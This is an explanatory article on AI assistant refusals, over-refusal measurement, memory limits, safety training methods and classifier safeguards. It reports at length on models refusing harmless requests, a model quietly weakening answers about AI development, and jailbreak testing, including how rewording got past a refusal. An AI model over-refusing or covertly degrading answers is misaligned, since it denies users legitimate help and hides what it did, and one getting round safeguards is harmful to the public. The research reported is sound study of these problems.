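# Safety and usefulness in AI assistants: how stricter refusals and memory limits affect users

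## What are refusals, over-refusals and assistant memory?

An AI assistant is a program, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, that answers written requests using a large language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to generate text. Developers make these assistants refuse some requests and limit what they keep in memory, the feature that carries facts about a user from one conversation to the next. These limits are meant to prevent harm, but they also affect people with harmless purposes, such as a security engineer who is refused help testing her own company's software, or someone with a food allergy who has to mention it every time he asks for a recipe.

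### Forms of refusal

A refusal is a reply, or a block in place of a reply, that withholds what the user asked for. The easiest kind to recognise is the flat refusal, in which the assistant says it will not help, with or without a reason. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent the same 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and sorted the refusals by the reason given. The models appealed to ethics or law in 70% of the refusals, gave no reason in 23%, cited their own rules in 6%, and claimed to be unable to help in 1%. The user goes without an answer in every case, but a refusal on ethical grounds puts the blame on the user, while one that cites policy puts it on the rules.

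Many refusals include an offer of other help. In the same sample, 55% offered help with a different task, and 39% supplied an alternative. These still count as refusals if the original question goes unanswered. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTEST*, give the example of a user who asks about smashing a piñata and is told to consider decorating it instead. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) calls this kind of reply an "indirect refusal" and counts it together with direct refusals.

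A partial answer gives the user some of what they asked for and leaves out the rest. Developers sometimes intend this. A safe completion, for example, helps as far as policy allows and omits the dangerous part. Other partial answers are muddled. When asked for good ways of killing time at an airport, an early version of Meta's Llama 2 model first declined to promote harmful activities and then listed pleasant ways to pass the time.

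The measured refusal rate depends heavily on whether partial answers count as refusals. *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of leading models on biological research prompts, reports a rate of 30.2% if only direct and indirect refusals count. Adding trials with no usable response raises it to 31.5%, and adding partial answers raises it to 47.3%.

A refusal is harder to spot when the model hedges its answer until it is useless. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) describes replies that look cooperative but are deliberately vague or incomplete. Tone doesn't reliably identify them, because a reply can open with warnings and then answer in full, or sound eager and contain nothing. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) labels replies by what the user can act on, so a soft deflection with no substance counts as a refusal, and a disclaimer followed by the requested content counts as compliance. Li and colleagues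 follow the same principle because they found models that announced a refusal and then did the task, and models that agreed to the task and then didn't do it.

A user may be unable to tell when an assistant has held something back. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that, according to a paragraph in the 319-page safety document for Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, the model would quietly weaken its answers when it detected requests about cutting-edge AI development. Researchers and developers objected within hours of the release. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* now lists a narrow set of these requests among those that lead to a visible switch to another model.

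That visible switch happens in the last form, the classifier block. A classifier is a smaller automated system that reads the user's input or the model's output and stops the exchange if it detects something dangerous, so the model may never write a refusal. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a page for software developers, the program that sent the request gets back a normal response marked as a refusal, usually with a label for the policy area, such as "cyber" or "bio". The block can come before any output, leaving the reply empty, or partway through an answer. In Anthropic's consumer apps, the user sees a notice and, for most kinds of blocked request, a less capable model answers instead. If automatic switching is turned off, the conversation pauses.

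*UniSAFE* (2026) makes the same distinction in different terms, calling a block by the system a "system-level" refusal and a written one a "model-level" refusal. Studies that examine only the written replies will miss system-level refusals. Li and colleagues found such blocks in 2% of their cases and left them out of the analysis. It is also debatable whether a block counts as a refusal when a weaker model then gives a good answer. The user still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one than the chosen model would have given.

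### Over-refusal, catch rate and false-refusal rate

Over-refusal is when a model refuses a request that the developer's policy would allow. For example, a programmer might ask, "How do I kill a Python process?" This is an ordinary question about how to stop a running program written in Python, a programming language, but a model may refuse to answer because of the word "kill".

In 2023, following anecdotes of models such as Llama 2 refusing plainly safe questions, Röttger and colleagues built XSTest, a set of prompts to test for this behaviour systematically. They named it "exaggerated safety". *FalseReject* (2025) notes that it is also called "false rejection" and "over-refusal". Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) use "over-refusal" in *Say No Too Often*, a survey of more than 40 papers, and call the opposite error "under-refusal".

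XSTest includes unsafe counterparts to its safe prompts, such as "kill a person" for "kill a Python process", because a model that answers everything would get a perfect score on the safe prompts alone. Any fair test has to record both whether the assistant should refuse each request and whether it did, which gives four possible outcomes.

| | Assistant refuses | Assistant answers |
|---|---|---|
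| Harmful request | Correct refusal | Under-refusal |
| Harmless request | Over-refusal | Correct answer |

Two rates follow from the table, one for each row:

- Catch rate = harmful requests refused ÷ all harmful requests
- False-refusal rate = harmless requests refused ÷ all harmless requests

Neither rate means much without the other. A model that refuses everything has a catch rate of 100%, but its false-refusal rate is also 100%. Röttger and colleagues describe such a model as perfectly harmless and completely useless.

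The share of an assistant's refusals that are mistakes can't be calculated from these two rates alone, because it also depends on how common harmful requests are. In a hypothetical example, an assistant with a catch rate of 95% and a false-refusal rate of 2% receives 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. It refuses 95 harmful requests and 198 harmless ones, so about two-thirds of its refusals are mistakes even though both rates look good.

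A developer who wants to catch more of the harmful requests can do it in two ways. The model can get better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or it can simply refuse more of everything. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separate these with signal detection theory, a method for studying yes-or-no judgements under uncertainty. Refusing a harmful request is a hit and refusing a harmless one is a false alarm. From the two rates they compute two further quantities:

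- Discriminability: d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-refusal rate)
- Criterion: c = −½ [z(catch rate) + z(false-refusal rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 95% becomes about 1.64. A higher d′ means the model separates the two kinds of request better. A lower c means it refuses both kinds more readily.

The invented assistant above has a d′ of about 3.7. Suppose its developer makes refusals more frequent until the catch rate reaches 99%, while the model's ability to tell requests apart stays the same. The formula then gives a false-refusal rate of about 8.5%. Out of the 10,000 requests, the assistant now stops four more harmful ones but also refuses roughly 640 more harmless ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on what the four harmful requests were for, and it may well be if one of them would have helped someone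 make a weapon.

Gupta and Tanwisuth found that system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of a conversation, affect the two quantities differently. They tested 13 models under eight kinds of system prompt. The kind of prompt accounted for about 29% of the variation in criterion that other factors left unexplained, but only 8% of the corresponding variation in discriminability. All 13 models refused more readily when the prompt told them to prioritise refusing unsafe requests than when it told them to prioritise answering. Clearer instructions also made the models refuse more readily, but didn't reliably improve discriminability. The evidence is weaker for the three leading commercial models, which were tested on only 28 to 30 requests each, compared with 850 for the other ten.

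This arithmetic requires classifying each request as benign or harmful, which often no one can do. For example, a request to find security holes in software is dual-use because the answer helps both defenders who want to patch them and attackers who want to exploit them. Yang and colleagues list the unclear boundary between benign and harmful among the field's open problems.

Developers also refuse some harmless requests on purpose. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of requests that the company knows are likely benign but that its classifiers block anyway so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Anthropic calls these blocks false positives, which puts them in the over-refusal cell of the table. That cell therefore includes both unintended refusals, like the Python case, and refusals that a developer has considered and accepted.

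### How assistant memory works

A language model by itself retains nothing about a user between conversations. Assistant memory stores facts about the user outside any one conversation and supplies them to later ones. The model reads these facts when they are supplied, rather than learning them the way it learned from its training text.

*Thinking Ahead* (2026), a research paper on memory retrieval, outlines one such system. Every few sessions, a language model reads the conversation logs and writes short statements about the user, such as preferences, plans and past events. The system adds new statements to a store and updates existing ones if something has changed. After 50 new statements have accumulated, the model merges those that are close in meaning and time. When the user later asks a question, the system compares it with the stored statements using embeddings, which are lists of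 numbers that represent meaning, and gives the closest matches to the assistant.

Commercial assistants handle memory differently. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude saves memories during the chat and files them under topics, which the user can read, edit and delete. If a user mentions that a deadline has moved, the next conversation starts with the new date. ChatGPT can draw on relevant context from saved memories, past chats, files and connected email when that is likely to improve a reply. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, it stores saved memories separately from the chat history, so deleting a conversation does not necessarily delete the memories saved from it.

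Memory limits can restrict what an assistant stores or how it uses what it has stored. Storage limits keep facts from being saved, mostly on sensitive topics such as health, religion, politics or ethnicity. Use limits allow a fact to stay in memory but restrict when the assistant may bring it up. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option is a use limit set by the user. It reduces future references to a fact but leaves the original source in place. Unlike a use limit, a storage limit helps protect the fact if someone else gets access to the data, but it also leaves the assistant without the fact when it would be useful.

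### What the two limits have in common, and where they part

Refusals and memory limits both apply to whole categories of content. Anthropic's classifiers for its Fable models block a large fraction of dual-use questions in biology, including virology, toxicology and drug design, and the company advises professional biologists against using those models for research. The classifiers cannot distinguish a pharmacologist from someone who intends to poison people. Similarly, a rule against storing health information covers both a psychiatric diagnosis and a gluten allergy, though few people would mind an assistant storing the allergy. Both categories include harmless cases because developers have to write the rules without knowing which individuals they will apply to.

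Refusals and memory limits differ mainly in whom they protect. Anthropic justifies its blocks in biology and cybersecurity by the risk of bioweapons and large-scale cyberattacks, which would harm people outside the conversation. In *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, it justifies the strictest of its memory rules by the user's own safety and privacy. But a refusal to describe methods of self-harm protects the person asking, and a limit on memory may also protect the user's family and colleagues, since memory can hold facts about them.

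This difference affects who may lift the limit. Users can reasonably accept a risk to their own privacy, so Claude has a setting that turns on memory for most sensitive topics. A developer has far less reason to let users turn off refusals about bioweapons, because they cannot accept that risk on everyone else's behalf.

A refusal usually interrupts the user at once, and she can rephrase the question or go elsewhere. But she may not notice that the assistant's memory left out a fact until weeks later, when it suggests a recipe with wheat, which she had said she avoids. She can then type the fact in again, which takes little effort each time but has to be done repeatedly.

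The safety checks on Anthropic's Fable models examine everything the model reads, including memory. A fact that the assistant saved in one conversation can therefore trigger a block in another, even if the user didn't type it there.

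## How do developers set how readily an assistant refuses?

Developers control refusals at four points. They write a policy, train the model to follow it, place standing instructions before each conversation, and run classifiers that can stop an exchange regardless of how the model would have answered. A harmless request gets a full answer only if it isn't blocked at any of these points.

### Written policy

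OpenAI publishes its policy as the Model Spec, a set of ranked instructions to its models. Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude, which leaves more to the model's judgement. Both companies acknowledge in these documents that refusing has downsides.

In *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), Anthropic asks for a model that is "exceptionally helpful" as well as honest, thoughtful and caring. It writes that unhelpfulness is never trivially "safe", and that it takes the risk of an overly cautious Claude as seriously as the risk of a harmful one. On this view, failing to help has a downside in most cases, though it is sometimes justified. Anthropic also sets hard constraints, such as never giving significant help to a bioweapons attack. In other cases, it wants Claude to weigh the values at stake.

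OpenAI settles more of these conflicts by rank. In the October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) sorted instructions into five levels, with each level overriding those below it:

- Root: OpenAI's fixed rules, mostly prohibitions, which nobody can lift within a conversation.
- System: OpenAI's rules that can vary with the product or with the user's age.
- Developer: instructions from the company or programmer who builds an application on the model.
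- User: instructions from the person in the conversation.
- Guideline: defaults that context alone can override. A user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has lifted the guideline against swearing without mentioning it.

The level of a refusal rule determines who can relax it. OpenAI wrote that it prefers to put as many instructions as possible at the lowest level, to avoid being paternalistic. If two rules at the highest level, called root, conflict, the model should default to inaction.

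OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the new edition as a way to help models use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness to intent is the foundation, and minimising harm means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering an action's foreseeable consequences.

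The new edition of OpenAI's Model Spec changes less about refusals than its new structure might suggest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two editions and found the list of absolute prohibitions unchanged and the ranking of instructions fundamentally the same. The new edition does warn against overruling people for their own good. OpenAI writes that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants risks paternalism "or worse". If a user is about to send an angry email, the model may point out that he could regret it, but the decision is his. Mowshowitz's main complaint is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach a model little about difficult cases. This limits their use against over-refusal, which happens largely in those cases.

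Some limits also protect the developer. One of the three goals in OpenAI's 2025 edition is to shield the company from legal and reputational harm. Anthropic weakened Claude Fable 5's answers about cutting-edge AI development because, it said, recent models can speed up their own development and using Claude to build competing models already breached its terms. Willison (2026) quotes these reasons from the model's safety document in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. A user who runs into a limit like this can't easily tell whether it is meant to protect the public, the company's business, or both.

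A written policy describes how models should behave, but they may fall short of it. OpenAI has said that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, according to Newsroom America. In March 2026, Guo and Wolfe (2026) released a set of tests for OpenAI that measures how closely its models follow the Spec.

When developers train a model, they in effect choose how many harmless requests it should refuse in order to stop one harmful answer, even if they don't think of it in those terms. Statements that over-caution has downsides give them a reason to reduce refusals but don't specify that number.

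### Training and the weight on safety

After a model has learned to generate text, developers train it further. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers, some of which are refusals. Developers then collect preference data by having people, or another model, compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. They use these choices to train a reward model, which scores new answers. In reinforcement learning, the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

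Developers can score safety and helpfulness separately and decide how to combine them, instead of using one overall rating that mixes the two. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, an OpenAI paper by Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), describes several earlier methods. Anthropic's Constitutional AI mixes or reweights the safety and helpfulness signals. Safe-RLHF sets a limit on harm, and training increases the weight on safety for as long as the model exceeds that limit. OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards split a policy into clauses and use them to give the model more detailed feedback.

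The simplest combination is a weighted sum:

reward = w × safety + (1 − w) × helpfulness

Here w is the weight on safety, between 0 and 1. Suppose that 100 people ask, in identical words, how to open a locked door without a key. Eighty-five are locked out of their own homes and 15 are burglars. A full answer scores 1 for helpfulness. It scores 1 for safety when a homeowner gets it and 0 when a burglar does, so its average safety score is 0.85. A refusal scores 1 for safety and 0 for helpfulness. The model can't tell the two groups apart, so it learns whichever reply has the higher average reward.

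| Weight on safety (w) | Average reward for answering | Reward for refusing | What the model learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.895 | 0.700 | Answer |
| 0.8 | 0.880 | 0.800 | Answer |
| 0.9 | 0.865 | 0.900 | Refuse |

Refusing scores higher than answering once the share of harmful askers exceeds (1 − w) ÷ w, where w is the weight on safety. That threshold is 43% at a weight of 0.7, 25% at 0.8 and 11% at 0.9. Moving the weight from 0.8 to 0.9 stops all 15 burglars but also turns away all 85 homeowners. The case is invented and its scores are crude, but any weighted sum has a threshold of this kind, and raising the weight on safety lowers that threshold.

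The example allows only two replies, but a model could also explain in general terms what a locksmith does and how to find one at night. Whether it learns to do so depends on whether developers reward that kind of reply in training.

### From refusals to safe completions

In August 2025, OpenAI described a change in how it trains models when to refuse. Its earlier reasoning models, such as o3, were trained to judge the request and then either comply in full or refuse. For GPT-5, the company switched to safe completions, a training method in which the answer is judged instead of the request.

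Yuan and colleagues illustrate the weakness of the older approach with two versions of a question about lighting a firework composition from a distance. Both ask for the same technical figures. o3 fully answered the version that reads like an engineering exercise but refused the one phrased more bluntly. Because the model reacted to how the intent sounded, careful wording was enough to get the information.

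OpenAI rewrote its policy on illegal activity to match the new training. Under the old policy, the model refused requests that came too close to asking for "advice or instructions" for wrongdoing. The revised test is whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to harm. If a user asks how car thieves steal cars, the model can now give a broad overview of commonly known methods. If the user states a harmful aim, such as wanting to blow up a building, the model should still refuse, even if the information requested is general enough to be allowed otherwise.

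The training has two stages. For the first, OpenAI gives a reasoning model a request, the relevant policy and an instruction to consult the policy. The model reasons about the request and picks one of three responses: a direct answer, a safe completion, or a refusal with a brief reason and some alternatives. Another model, which also has the policy, filters out unsafe answers. OpenAI then trains the assistant on the request, the reasoning and the answer, with the policy text removed, so that the assistant learns to apply the policy without seeing it.

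In the reinforcement learning stage, one grader scores safety (s) and another scores helpfulness (h), each from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

reward = h × s

A severe violation has a safety score of 0, so it earns nothing however helpful it is. An empty refusal also earns almost nothing, because its helpfulness is close to 0. An answer can score well for helpfulness by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal and offering useful alternatives.

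If the grader in the earlier locked-door example gave partial marks for safety, full instructions might score 1 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. General guidance might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, and a bare refusal might score 0 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. These scores are invented for illustration.

| Reply | Weighted sum (w = 0.9) | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 0.37 | 0.30 |
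| General guidance | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Bare refusal | 0.90 | 0.00 |

General guidance scores highest under both formulas. A bare refusal scores zero under the product but almost as high as general guidance under the weighted sum, so the weighted sum barely penalizes a model that refuses habitually.

Because the reward multiplies helpfulness by safety, developers have no weight to adjust, so they set strictness through the safety grader. If a stricter policy gave general guidance only 0.5 for safety, the reward for that guidance would fall to 0.30. A polite refusal that refers the user to a locksmith, with 0.4 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, would then earn more, at 0.40. Multiplying the scores also lets greater helpfulness make up for a small safety violation. Full instructions with a safety score of 0.7 would earn more than general guidance with a perfect safety score. How well the method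 keeps a model within the policy therefore depends on how heavily the grader penalizes small violations.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on two pairs of models. The first was a controlled pair, intended to differ only in safety training. The second was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which people actually used but which also differ in many other ways. Each model answered about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT traffic four times each. An automated grader marked every answer safe or unsafe and rated the helpfulness of the safe ones from 1 to 4.

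| Intent of the request | Safety, controlled pair | Helpfulness, controlled pair | Safety, o3 to GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | About the same | Small gain | Smaller gain |
| Dual-use | Better | Small gain | Up 9 percentage points |
| Malicious | About the same | Gain of more than 1 point | Up 10 percentage points |

Helpfulness improves most on malicious requests, largely because of how it is scored. A flat refusal scores 1, a reply that offers only safety education scores 2, and one with concrete alternatives can score 3. Replacing "I can't help with that" with a considerate refusal therefore raises the score even though the user still doesn't get what he asked for. The intent grader tended to label dual-use requests malicious, so some of these users had legitimate purposes. For plainly harmless requests, the controlled comparison found only a small improvement. It measured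 helpfulness rather than the false-refusal rate, so it doesn't show how many refusals were avoided.

Safe completion can also give a harmless user less help than before. A licensed display technician asking the firework question would have got more help from o3 than from GPT-5, which withheld the figures, referred the user to professional standards and manufacturers' data sheets, and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers.

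The evidence on safety is stronger, particularly on the severity of the remaining failures. On 620 requests related to biological risk, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. In the controlled pair, safety on these requests was equal and helpfulness rose by about half a point. The controlled model was slightly less safe on malicious requests for help with illegal activity, though Yuan and colleagues judge that the extra failures were probably of low severity.

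They also had people compare the answers to 2,000 requests about illegal activity, without showing them OpenAI's policy. In the controlled pair, reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. The reviewers found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other answer more helpful in 30%, and rated the rest as ties. For GPT-5 Thinking against o3, the figures were 90% and 85% for safety, and 56% and 32% for helpfulness. The reviewers' judgments did not depend on the automated grader's scale, so they are better evidence that the new answers are more useful. However, OpenAI ran the study on its own models, and the reviewers rated answers to other people's requests rather than using the models for their own tasks.

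According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company adopted safe completion as the refusal style in its Model Spec in September 2025, and a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduced "unnecessary dead ends" and caveats. Researchers elsewhere share this aim. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for instance, does not change which requests a model refuses, but steers the reply towards explanations and constructive alternatives.

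### System prompts and context

A developer can change a system prompt in minutes, which is much faster than retraining a model. A company that builds a homework app on GPT might instruct the model to discuss only schoolwork. The model will then refuse many requests that OpenAI's policy allows. The company can also relax defaults set at the developer level or below, but it can't override a root rule.

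OpenAI gives these companies broad latitude because it expects developers who impose overly restrictive rules on their users to be less competitive in an open market. This is plausible for a shopper choosing between two chatbots, but less so for an employee whose company picked the assistant, or for someone who doesn't realise there are extra rules. OpenAI notes that users may be unaware of any system or developer messages.

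OpenAI uses system-level instructions to adjust the model's behaviour for the product and the user. OpenAI says that in December 2025 it added principles for users aged 13 to 17, under which the model should refuse to take part in violent or sexualised role-play, dangerous activities, or attempts to conceal harm. It has also committed never to use system messages in products such as ChatGPT to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity, though that promise concerns slanted answers more than refusals.

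Gupta and Tanwisuth found that system prompts mostly change how readily a model refuses in general. To tell harmful requests from harmless ones, the model needs information about the person and their purpose. Newsroom America reports that the October 2026 Spec has a new subsection on context, which explains how the model should use conversations, memories and other evidence to understand what people intend. According to Mowshowitz's summary, the model should use a person's history without overgeneralising from it or letting it override the details of a request.

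Memory limits can affect refusals. If an assistant remembers that a user is a nurse, it has reason to interpret a question about overdoses differently than it would with no background. A limit on storing health or employment details could remove the fact that would have made a harmless purpose clear. Relying on such details is also risky, because anyone can tell an assistant that they are a nurse.

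### Classifiers and their thresholds

A classifier scores how likely each exchange is to be harmful, and the system blocks any exchange that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful exchanges but also more harmless ones. The discriminability formula from the previous section shows how quickly the number of harmless exchanges blocked rises. The example here is an invented classifier with a d′ of 3.7, the same as the invented assistant in that section, and only its threshold changes.

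| Harmless requests blocked | Blocked per million harmless requests | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 500 | 66% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 73% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 92% |
| 5% | 50,000 | 98% |

Raising the share of harmless requests blocked from 0.1% to 1% blocks 9,000 more per million and increases the catch rate by 19 percentage points. Going from 1% to 5% blocks another 40,000 and adds only about 6 points. A developer who wants those 6 points has to block many more harmless requests, build a better classifier, or exempt users such as verified professionals from the block.

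Anthropic has published the most detailed account of building a better classifier. It trains its Constitutional Classifiers on examples that a language model generates from a list of written rules. Anthropic calls this list a constitution, but it is separate from Claude's constitution and covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For example, the rules allow help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals.

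Anthropic tests its Constitutional Classifiers against jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that get round a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) found that this version also made Claude use 23.7% more computation and raised its refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations from Claude.ai. That rise amounts to about 19 conversations, so the estimate is rough.

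The 2025 paper presented this as a limited impact on users, but *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, reported that the same refusal rate and computing overhead had made the system less viable to deploy. At about one extra refusal in every 260 conversations, an assistant with millions of users would produce thousands of extra refusals a day.

The 2026 team adjusted the main classifiers to block 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, rather than choosing a catch rate and accepting whatever false refusals came with it. The team then compared how well different designs resisted attack at that setting. This makes the comparison fairer, since a classifier can't look stronger simply by blocking more.

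In the first of three design changes, the developers replaced the separate input and output filters with one "exchange" classifier that evaluates the answer together with the question. This improved robustness, because an answer can look harmless until it is read in context, but it increased the computation required by half.

To bring the cost down, they then put a small, cheap classifier in front, which screens all traffic and passes about 10% of it to a larger, more accurate one. Because a flag from the first classifier leads to a second check rather than a refusal, it can be oversensitive without users noticing. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI has a similar two-tier system, but its first tier checks whether the topic is a risky one, such as biology, while Anthropic's checks for attempts to get round the safeguards.

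In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity while it writes. The model has already computed those numbers, so the probe adds almost no computation. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system then combines both scores, weighting the probe 55% and the classifier 45%.

| System | Computing cost (old design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack attempts | Real traffic refused |
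|---|---|---|---|
| Old design, rebuilt | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is that the final version needs less computation than the original system. Anthropic puts the added computation at roughly 1% for its model Claude Opus 4, down from 23.7% for the original.

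Refusals of harmless requests fell less than Anthropic's announcement suggests. The company describes the final refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop, which is correct relative to the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the old design, it refused only 0.073% of real traffic, which makes the drop about a third. The rest of the difference probably comes from changes in traffic, training and thresholds between the two studies. The final version also refuses somewhat more often than either of the intermediate designs, so the probe made the system cheaper to run, and possibly more robust, but slightly increased refusals.

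The 0.05% figure comes from running the classifiers in the background on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025 to January 2026. It counts every flagged request, including any that were dangerous, so at most 0.05% of traffic was wrongly flagged. But an average over all traffic is a poor guide to how often particular groups are wrongly flagged. Most people never ask about pathogens or toxins, and Cunningham and colleagues noticed that the probe flagged benign scientific requests more often than the other classifiers did.

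The robustness figures are based on very small counts. A serious vulnerability here means an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions about weapons. Testers found 13 in 695,000 attempts on the old design and one in 198,000 on the final version. At the old rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four, so luck could account for part of the improvement. Nobody in the final test found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single strategy that works across the questions. Paid testers of the two-stage system also found none that fully worked, but experts outside the programme later did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

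All these figures describe classifiers for one narrow class of weapons. The blocks on Anthropic's newer Fable models are much broader, so a refusal rate of 0.05% is a poor guide to how often those models will refuse a biologist or a security engineer.

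## Why do models refuse harmless requests, and can training fix it?

Developers teach a model to refuse by training it on harmful requests paired with refusals. These examples don't mark which part of a request made it harmful. The model can therefore learn to associate refusal with harmless wording in those requests, and then refuse people who use that wording for ordinary purposes.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a request for help making a fake testimonial video, in which actors pose as satisfied customers. Only the deception is harmful, but the request also contains the phrase "Can you help me" and mentions creating a video and endorsing a product. A model that links any of these to refusal may refuse to help a shop owner who wants to film real customers. Developers usually add ordinary requests with helpful answers to the training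 data, which should weaken such links. But if none of those requests involves product videos, the link between product videos and refusal may remain.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests can also make it refuse many more harmless ones. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an open model that anyone can download and retrain, to refuse harmful political requests. Its rate of unsafe responses across a broader range of topics fell from 26% to 0.1%. But its false-refusal rate on XSTest, the set of safe prompts that sound dangerous, rose from 2% to 74%.

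### Refusal triggers

Xue and colleagues call these harmless cues "refusal triggers". To find them, they asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to list the harmless events in each harmful request in their training data, then rewrite the request to keep only those events. For example, a question about breaking into a locked filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet and retrieving documents legally. As a check, they sent each rewritten request back to GPT-4o and repeated the process if it didn't answer.

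They then tested whether safety training made a model refuse the rewritten requests, using a version of Meta's Llama 3 8B already altered to remove most of its refusals. Before safety training, the model refused 4% of the triggers. After training on harmful requests and refusals alone, it refused all of them, but that isn't very informative, since a model trained only on refusals may learn to refuse almost anything.

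A second run, which gave ordinary requests 80% of the weight in training, is better evidence. The model still refused 71% of the triggers. The rate fell to 64% when GPT-4o reworded them and dropped one detail, and to 45% when it could drop several. The model was more likely to answer a harmless request when it was less similar to the harmful one behind it.

Xue and colleagues also compared a Llama 2 model's internal activity on different requests. The harmless questions it refused produced activity closer to that of the triggers than the questions it answered did. This fits the account, though it is only a correlation.

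To fix this, they add the triggers to the training data, paired with helpful answers. The filing cabinet then appears in both a harmful and a harmless request, so it no longer predicts a refusal. They made 248 such examples and compared them with about 22,000 general examples from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers. The table shows the results for the altered Llama 3 model.

| Test | Before safety training | Trained with general examples | Trained with triggers |
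|---|---|---|---|
| False refusals, everyday questions (Koala) | 5% | 57% | 21% |
| False refusals, school maths (GSM8K) | 0% | 96% | 1% |
| False refusals, database questions (SQL-1K) | 1% | 99% | 5% |
| False refusals, hard borderline questions (OR-Bench) | 17% | 99.9% | 59% |
| Catch rate, SORRY-Bench | 14% | 99% | 92% |
| Catch rate, HEx-PHI | 15% | 100% | 98% |

Supervised fine-tuning sharply reduced false refusals, but it also lowered the catch rate on SORRY-Bench by 7 percentage points. Reinforcement learning lowered the catch rate more, from 92% to 75%.

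The comparison also overstates the remedy's benefit. A model that refuses 96% of school maths problems is far more cautious than anything a company would release, so it had a lot of room to improve. On everyday questions, much of the gain came from refusing fewer requests of every kind, including harmful ones. The measure of how well a model separates harmful from harmless requests, d′, rises only from about 2.0 to 2.2 when calculated from the Koala and SORRY-Bench figures. The clearest gains are in maths and database work, where words such as "inject" and "drop" have ordinary technical meanings.

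All these models had 7 or 8 billion parameters. The team also detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which misses the vague, useless answers described earlier.

Information that should make a request look legitimate may also trigger refusals. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) reports that small models refused more when the prompt described a legal setting, including when it invoked legal authority. It cites a study of cybersecurity requests in which explicit authorisation also increased refusals. This may be because people trying to trick a model often claim to have permission, so the claim becomes associated with refusal.

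### Training on reasons alone

Xue and colleagues changed the harmless requests in the training data, whereas Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, changed the refusals. A refusal in a training set usually consists of a stock statement, such as "I'm unable to assist with that request", and a rationale, which explains what is wrong with the request. Kim and Kim trained four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, and varied only the form of the refusals.

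The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B. XSTest and OKTest contain harmless questions that sound dangerous, while AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct contain harmful requests.

| Refusals used in training | False refusals, XSTest | False refusals, OKTest | Catch rate, AdvBench | Catch rate, MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement and rationale | 61% | 59% | 98% | 98% |
| Statement only | 52% | 56% | 97% | 98% |
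| Rationale only | 29% | 40% | 98% | 94% |
| Rationale that names the requested action | 20% | 28% | 96% | 95% |

The false-refusal rates are high partly because the automated judge counted any reply with a disclaimer as a refusal, even if the answer followed.

A model trained only on rationales still refuses harmful requests, but without an explicit refusal statement. When asked how to blow up a house, it replied that this was illegal and dangerous and could kill people. It gave instructions for blowing up a balloon, whereas the model trained on both refusal statements and rationales apologised and declined.

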